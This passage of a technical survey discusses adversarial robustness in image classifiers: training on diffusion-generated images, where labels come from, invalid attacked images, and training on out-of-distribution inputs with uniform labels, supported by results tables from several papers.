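### How much image quality matters

Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effect of quality by making images with the same diffusion model but different numbers of denoising steps. With 5 steps the FID was 35.54, with 10 it was 2.48 and with 20 it was 1.82. They trained more than 200 combinations of network and dataset and fitted the loss under attack with

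$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of network parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. $B$ and $E$ get larger as the images get worse. $E$ is the loss that remains however large the network and the dataset become. Its fitted value is 0.56 for images with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 for perfect images. With poor images, extra computing is better used on a larger network than on more images.

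Huang and colleagues doubt that image quality is the main reason generated images help. They note that diffusion images are easier to classify than real ones, and that networks trained on them can separate the classes using fewer internal dimensions. Ouyang and colleagues reached a related conclusion by theory. They considered two classes whose features have averages $\mu$ and $-\mu$, with the same random spread around them, and a linear classifier that trains on real and synthetic data. When the synthetic data are plentiful, the best averages for robust accuracy are

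$$\pm\, c\,(\mu - \varepsilon)$$

where the program subtracts $\varepsilon$ from every feature and a larger $c$ is better. Suppose $\mu$ is (0.5, 0.1) and the budget is 0.1. The best synthetic classes then differ only in the first feature, since an attacker can cancel the second. The ideal synthetic data in this model are deliberately unrealistic, with exaggerated differences between classes. Photographs are far more complicated than two round clouds of points, but the result may help explain why FID, which rewards realism, does not fully predict robust accuracy.

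The diffusion model's internal features can also help train the classifier. Huang and colleagues added a training signal that pulls the classifier's own features towards them. This raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% for a smaller transformer trained on 50 million generated images, and from 55.27% to 57.71% for a WideResNet trained without generated images.

### Where the labels come from

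Gowal and colleagues took their labels from an ordinary classifier (pseudo-labels), while Wang and colleagues used the class they had requested from the generator.

Pseudo-labels include the classifier's mistakes. If the 95.68% accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' classifier also held on generated images, about 4.3 million of their 100 million images would have had the wrong label. Generating images of a requested class avoids that classifier, but the label is wrong whenever the generator produces something else. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only the top-scoring images, though their filter probably also removes unusual but correctly labeled images and leaves the easy ones.

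Images from text-to-image generators get their labels from the prompts. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues, 2024) describes one set of 1.2 million prompts, each made from a class name, its parent category and a place. The parent category can separate two meanings of a word, such as "crane" the bird and "crane" the lifting machine.

### Training on synthetic images alone

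Real images add little to adversarial training when the generated images are good. Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while training a smaller transformer, and measured its accuracy against a 40-step projected gradient descent attack.

| Share of generated images | Unaltered accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 80% | 94.17% | 73.52% |
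| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network only on synthetic images, and it reached 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, above the previous record of 71.07%. Their best network used one real image for every seven synthetic ones. In both cases real data still contributed indirectly, because the diffusion models learned from CIFAR-10's training images.

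Singh and colleagues found the opposite for models trained on images from general text-to-image generators, without adversarial training. They tested the models on ImageNet photographs, using an attack that could change each pixel by at most 1/255.

| Network | Training images | Unaltered accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million real | 80.12% | 16.71% |
| ResNet-50 | About 1.2 million synthetic | 42.89% | 1.27% |
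| Vision transformer | 1.2 million real | 76.78% | 20.45% |
| Vision transformer | 16 million synthetic | 50.96% | 5.06% |

The models trained on synthetic images were much less accurate even on unaltered photographs, which explains some of the difference under attack. But the attack also reduced their accuracy by a larger proportion. The ResNet trained on real images kept 21% of its unaltered accuracy, while the one trained on synthetic images kept 3%. A model trained without class labels on 600 million synthetic images kept 8%. Of three similar models trained on real images, two kept 12% and 22%, and the third, MAE, kept 2%.

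Two differences could explain why these results disagree with the CIFAR-10 ones. Singh and colleagues' models had no adversarial training, and their images came from a generator trained on pictures from across the web instead of the photographs in the test. No experiment here tests the two differences separately. Singh and colleagues got the best robustness by mixing real and synthetic images.

### Altered images that no longer match their labels

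In the formula that Bartoldson and colleagues fitted, robust accuracy levels off at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect synthetic images and unlimited computing. To find out why, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the altered versions of the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled the team's best network.

An altered image counted as valid if at least two of the four people gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, although all were within the pixel range and the budget. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong label, because the attack had produced a fairly clear picture of something else. Assuming people would correctly label every image that the network did, their average accuracy on the whole altered test set would be 90.46%, close to the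 ceiling in the fitted formula. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The result comes from only three raters on one team, who were looking at pictures 32 pixels wide. But it matches what Tramèr and colleagues found on digits, and here the budget is the standard one. It also casts doubt on the theory of Gowal and colleagues, which assumes that no two realistic images within the budget of each other belong to different classes. Preliminary results from Bartoldson and colleagues indicate that the attacks used during training produce invalid images too, so a network can train on a picture of one animal with the label of another.

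## Out-of-distribution inputs used on purpose

The methods described so far either reject an input outside the valid domain or label it with a class. A program can also keep such an input and train the network to be unsure about it, usually with a target that gives every class the same probability. This only requires deciding that the input belongs to none of the classes.

### Why networks become confident far from the data

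The main reason for doing this comes from Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They proved that, in almost every direction, a common type of network becomes nearly certain of one class as the input moves far enough out. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. It has four steps:

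1. The input space splits into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and inside each region every class score is a linear function of the input.
2. A straight line that leaves one of these regions never comes back to it. A line that starts at the origin therefore crosses a limited number of regions and stays in the last one forever.
3. In the last region, each class score changes at a constant rate along the line. Unless two classes tie, one of them gains steadily on all the others.
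4. The class probabilities depend on the differences between scores. These differences grow without limit, so the probability of the leading class approaches 100%.

The argument fails only if two classes have identical slopes in the last region, which is very unlikely in a normally trained network.

Suppose a single feature separates class A, with records between 2 and 4, from class B, with records between 6 and 8. A small network computes the score of B minus the score of A as

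$$g(x) = x - 5 - 1.5\,\max(0,\ x-8)$$

and gives B the probability $1/(1+e^{-g(x)})$.

| Feature value | 2 | 8 | 9 | 14 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $g(x)$ | −3 | 3 | 2.5 | 0 | −3 | −8 |
| Prediction | A, 95% | B, 95% | B, 92% | tie | A, 95% | A, 99.97% |

The network classifies every record correctly, but it assigns 30 to A with near certainty even though the nearest records all belong to B. This prediction depends on the network's slope beyond 8, where there are no records to correct it.

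The theorem gives no guarantee just past the end of a range. The network in the example is slightly less confident at 9 than at 8, so a small margin need not produce extreme confidence. But a faulty record can greatly extend a range, and features such as loan amounts or bytes sent have no natural upper limit. At such extreme values, high confidence is not evidence that a label is correct. Hein and colleagues point out that neither rescaling the probabilities nor refusing to answer when confidence is low catches these inputs.

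Images have a known pixel range, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Hein and colleagues tested how much that helps by multiplying every pixel value in random noise images by a growing factor until the network was 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. They then clipped the scaled images back to the valid range. On all four datasets they tested, the network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images. Scaling by 8.1 and clipping sets about 88% of a noise image's values to the maximum, so the network was confidently classifying a nearly white picture.

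Some classifiers do become unsure far from the data. A radial basis function network scores an input by its closeness to the training records, and each record's contribution fades with distance. If $\gamma$ sets how fast it fades, $K$ is the number of classes and $\alpha$ is the largest total difference between two classes' weights, every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest record satisfies

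$$r^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{\alpha}{\log(1+K\epsilon)}$$

With two classes, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 10$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this distance is about 2.5. Any input further than that from every record gets a predicted probability between 49% and 51% for each class. Hein and colleagues called finding neural networks with the same property an important open problem.

### Training on noise towards low confidence

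Their remedy changes the training instead of the network. Half of each batch consists of real images with their labels, and the other half consists of noise on which the program penalises confidence. The noise is either random pixels or a training image with its pixels shuffled, blurred in both cases. In the stronger version, the program first searches around each noise image $z$ for the point where the network is most confident:

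$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} L(\theta, x_i, y_i) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\ \max_k\ \log p_k(u)\Big]$$

Here $p_k(u)$ is the probability that the network gives class $k$, and the budget $\varepsilon$ is 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The program has the same min-max structure as adversarial training, but it adversarially perturbs only the noise, not the real images.

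The table gives the average confidence of three networks trained on CIFAR-10, in percent. With ten classes, the lowest possible confidence is 10%.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Noise added | Attacked noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Noise | 82.5 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 100 | 98.5 | 11.2 |
| House numbers | 80.0 | 32.7 | 26.3 |
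| CIFAR-100 | 76.4 | 76.1 | 76.4 |
| CIFAR-10, attacked | 100 | 100 | 63.3 |

Training on ordinary noise also made the network much less confident on house numbers, but an attacker could restore nearly all of the confidence by altering the noise further. Attacking the noise during training prevented this, and the error on CIFAR-10 test images fell from 8.87% to 8.44%. This training also lowered confidence on attacked photographs, which the network had never seen in training.

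Neither kind of noise training made the network any less confident on CIFAR-100 (fifth row), which contains small photographs much like those in CIFAR-10 but of other things. In the scaling test, the median factor needed to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3 for the CIFAR-10 network, so it still reached high confidence, but typically at larger factors. For the CIFAR-100 network, the median stayed at 9.9.

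These results date from 2018, but Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) note in *One Model, Many Behaviors* that modern models still often give confident wrong answers on unfamiliar inputs.

### Uniform labels in adversarial training

Low-confidence training can also serve the older goal of classifying attacked inputs correctly. Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, add images from outside the task to adversarial training and give each one a uniform label, $t_{\text{unif}}$, meaning an equal probability for every class:

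$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x_o}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x_o+\delta, t_{\text{unif}})\Big]$$

The first term is ordinary adversarial training. The second does the same to each outside image $x_o$, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

The explanation starts from an older distinction between robust features, which follow the label closely, and non-robust features, which follow it weakly and can easily be reversed by an attacker. Suppose an animal classifier recognises frogs partly by a faint, grainy texture, and a photograph of a wall has the same texture. Training on the wall with a uniform label penalises any use of the texture, so the classifier gives the texture less weight. The wall has no frog's outline, so the weight on outlines is mostly unaffected.

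Lee and colleagues worked this out for a two-class linear model with one robust feature. The outside images have the same non-robust features as the real ones, with strength $\eta$, but their robust feature is centred on zero. If an attack shifts the non-robust features by $\lambda$, the expected gradients are about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda \ \text{ for the robust weight}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(\eta+\lambda) \ \text{ for each non-robust weight}$$

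With $\eta = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, training lowers the non-robust weights three times as fast as the robust one. Because it lowers both, the real images remain necessary and $\alpha$ needs tuning. The model also assumes that the outside images share the real images' non-robust features exactly, which real datasets can meet only roughly.

The experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels. The outside images for both CIFAR datasets came from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 was drawn, and those for the ImageNet subset came from the other 990 ImageNet classes. Batches were the same size with and without outside images, so the new method used half as many real images per step. TRADES, in the table, is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack. All figures are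 accuracies in percent at a budget of about 8/255.

| Data | Training | Unaltered | 100-step gradient attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 87.48 | 49.92 | 48.29 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, outside images | 86.63 | 56.77 | 49.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 85.24 | 55.69 | 52.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES, outside images | 86.76 | 59.66 | 54.63 |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 61.37 | 24.66 | 22.76 |
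| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial, outside images | 61.54 | 30.02 | 25.36 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 58.84 | 30.24 | 26.91 |
| CIFAR-100 | TRADES, outside images | 63.07 | 34.23 | 27.83 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Adversarial | 82.80 | 48.77 | 48.34 |
| ImageNet, ten classes | Adversarial, outside images | 81.91 | 59.03 | 53.83 |

The gains are 4 to 10 points against the gradient attack but 0.9 to 5.5 against AutoAttack, which is stronger and so a more reliable test. Lee and colleagues also found that a larger $\alpha$ made the network more robust to the gradient attack but less robust to CW, another strong attack. The gain on CIFAR-10, under two points, is of the same order as the one Gowal and colleagues got from blurry Gaussian images with class labels.

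Adding images that look nothing like the task's own also helped a little. Under a 20-step CW attack, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 alone gave 51.11% accuracy. Adding images of house numbers raised this to 52.21%, Simpsons characters to 52.15% and product photographs of clothes to 51.70%. Lee and colleagues say it is hard to predict whether a given set of outside images will help.

The method can also help ordinary training, mostly when data are scarce. Adding out-of-distribution images raised accuracy on unattacked images from 65.44% to 72.49% with 2,500 CIFAR-10 training images, but only from 94.46% to 95.20% with the full training set.

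A later experiment casts doubt on the gain in robust accuracy. In *HALO*, Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie (2025) trained a network on CIFAR-10 with and without a uniform-label term for outside images, keeping the other settings the same. Adding the term left accuracy under AutoAttack almost unchanged (47.62% without it, 47.55% with it) and raised accuracy on unaltered images from 83.64% to 84.22%. The main improvement was in the network's ability to tell real images from outside images. This was measured by AUC, the chance that the network rates a random outside image as stranger than a random real one, which is 50% for guessing. AUC rose from 76.3% to 92.0%, and from 43.7% to 60.4% when an attacker altered both kinds of image.

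### Near outliers and far outliers

Papers in this area call the added inputs outliers. Near outliers resemble the real data in style and content but don't belong to any of its classes. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 photographs are near outliers and noise is a far outlier. Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2024) showed in *RODEO* why an outlier's distance from the real data matters, using a model in which real inputs and outliers form two round clouds of the same size.

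In a one-dimensional example, real inputs are centred on 0 and the outliers that arrive in use are centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. An attacker can shift any input by 0.5. The best boundary for the training data lies halfway between 0 and the centre of the training outliers.

| Centre of training outliers | Boundary | Real inputs wrongly rejected | Outliers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
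| 2 | 1 | 30.9% | 0.6% |
| 4 | 2 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 6 | 3 | 0.6% | 30.9% |
| 8 | 4 | 0.02% | 69.1% |

Their theorem describes the lower rows, where the training outliers are at least as far away as the real ones and the total error grows with distance. In the top row, the training outliers are too near, so the network rejects almost a third of real inputs.

Training outliers also need to lie in every direction from the valid data. If they all lie above 0, the network learns only an upper boundary and accepts any input below 0, however extreme. A feature range therefore needs training outliers beyond both its upper and lower ends.

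Mirzaei and colleagues generate outliers that are varied but close to the real images. They add noise to real images and have a diffusion model remove it while steering the result towards a related but different label, such as "nail" or "broken screw" for a screw. They then use a second model, which scores how well an image matches a text, to discard results that still look too much like the original class. They train the detector on attacked versions of both the real images and the outliers.

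The comparison below changes only the source of outliers. It gives AUC in percent, before and after an attack, for detectors that learn one class of a dataset and must detect everything else.

| Source of training outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Head CT scans | Average of six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 64.4 / 15.2 | 60.1 / 11.6 | 59.0 / 0.5 | 54.8 / 7.1 |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3 / 69.3 | 90.0 / 42.8 | 61.8 / 1.3 | 76.6 / 36.5 |
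| Generated near outliers | 87.4 / 70.2 | 99.4 / 94.6 | 87.3 / 68.6 | 85.1 / 65.6 |

On CIFAR-10, ordinary photographs did as well as the generated outliers because they are already near the data. For head scans, a photograph of a dog is a far outlier, and the detector trained on such photographs failed completely under attack. Random draws from the empty corners of a relaxed box are probably poor outliers too, since most of them lie far from every record.

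In *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, Mirzaei and Mathis (2024) create outliers as internal features rather than images. They train a classifier adversarially, fit a Gaussian to each class's features, and sample points where the Gaussian's density is low. They then train another layer to satisfy a stability condition from control theory, under which small disturbances die out and in-distribution inputs and outliers settle at separate resting points. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution data, AUC under attack was 80.1%, compared with 37.8% for RODEO. With the datasets swapped, the figures were 67.0% and 29.0%.

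The low-density outliers account for little of this. Leaving out the step that samples them lowered AUC under attack by 3.6 points, while replacing the stability training with an ordinary loss lowered it to 17.6%. The density threshold is also hard to interpret. Mirzaei and Mathis suggest 0.001, but a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction has a density below 0.001 even at its centre when there are eight or more features. Depending on the features' scale, a fixed threshold may therefore accept typical points as outliers, much as a single Δ means different things for different genes.

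The figures also depend heavily on which out-of-distribution images are used in testing. RODEO's paper reports 69.5% under attack for CIFAR-10, averaged over several out-of-distribution datasets, some as easy to distinguish from CIFAR-10 as MNIST digits, whereas the 37.8% comes from CIFAR-100 alone. With HALO, the method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, AUC under attacks on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images was 70.6% for texture images and 48.9% for CIFAR-100, slightly worse than guessing. When CIFAR-100 was the in-distribution dataset, no method they tested exceeded 50% under those attacks.

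Krumpl and colleagues found the same pattern without attacks. They ran 21 detection methods on 56 versions of one network, each trained differently on ImageNet. The type of out-of-distribution input explained 34% of the variation in AUC, more than any other factor, and near outliers were the hardest type to detect.

### Two labelling errors at the edge of the domain

A synthetic record just outside a class's feature range may still belong to that class, belong to another class, or not correspond to anything real. Giving it the original class's label is wrong in the second case, and labeling it "no class" is wrong in the first two.

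The exam records give an example of the class-label error. With a budget of 2, the relaxed range of correct answers for passing students is 9 to 19. One of the 11 whole numbers in that range, 9, is below the pass mark, so one draw in 11 produces a fail labelled "pass". No real record in the training data has 9 correct answers, so nothing there contradicts the label. A mislabelled record like this does far more damage than one with 21 attempted questions, because real students outside the training data do score 9.

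The two errors also differ in size. If a network is large enough, the probabilities that minimise its average loss at any one point are simply the average of the labels there. Suppose one real passing student and three synthetic records fall on the same point:

| Label of the three synthetic records | Pass | Fail | No class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 100% | 0% | – |
| Fail | 25% | 75% | – |
| Half pass, half fail | 62.5% | 37.5% | – |
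| A separate "no class" answer | 25% | 0% | 75% |

A wrong class label reverses the answer as soon as the synthetic records outnumber the real ones, and so does a separate "no class" answer. The uniform label lowers the confidence but leaves the right class in front. For $n$ real records of one class and $m$ outliers with uniform labels among $K$ classes, the right class gets

$$\frac{n + m/K}{n+m}$$

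and every other class gets $(m/K)/(n+m)$. With one real record, nine outliers and ten classes, this is 19% against 9%. The network still ranks the classes correctly, but any system that ignores answers below, say, 50% will turn this student away.

That drawback affects real inputs outside the usual ranges, which are sometimes common. If the five leukaemia genes were independent, 60% of new AML patients would fall outside the feature box for their disease. Training the network towards "no class" on everything outside the boxes would make it unsure about most new AML patients. Average test accuracy might barely reflect this when most test records resemble the training data, as they do for photographs.

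Hein and colleagues considered this risk and argued that random noise almost never coincides with a real image. That is true for images but not for small tables. The relaxed box for the exam, with the limit of 20 questions applied, contains 187 pairs of whole numbers, and 142 of them are possible results. Labelling uniform draws from this box "no class" would therefore be wrong about three times in four. Drawing only from outside the box does not solve the problem, because possible results lie there too, such as a student who attempted three questions and got two right.

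Using the network's low confidence to pick out-of-distribution inputs is no better. When Krumpl and colleagues used the highest class probability to separate real images from out-of-distribution ones, AUC was 90.7% for real images that the network classified correctly and 67.7% for those it got wrong. Hard real inputs are therefore difficult to tell apart from out-of-distribution ones by confidence, and a program that relabelled low-confidence inputs would also relabel many of them.

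An attacker can also cause the second error deliberately by altering a real input until the network rejects it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested ATOM, a method that attacks only the outliers during training, on distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. Its AUC fell from 91.4% to 3.3% when they attacked the real images. They reproduced the effect in two dimensions, with two square regions for the classes and two for outliers. Training with attacks on only the real points or only the outliers left the other group unprotected, while a network trained with attacks on both resisted both.

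Records that break a true relation constraint avoid the second error. No student gets 17 correct answers from 14 attempts, so a uniform label on (14, 17) cannot affect a real student's record. Such a record is also a near outlier, since both of its values come from real students. Adversarial training on tables usually discards or repairs these records. The methods in this section all use images and have no equivalent of them.
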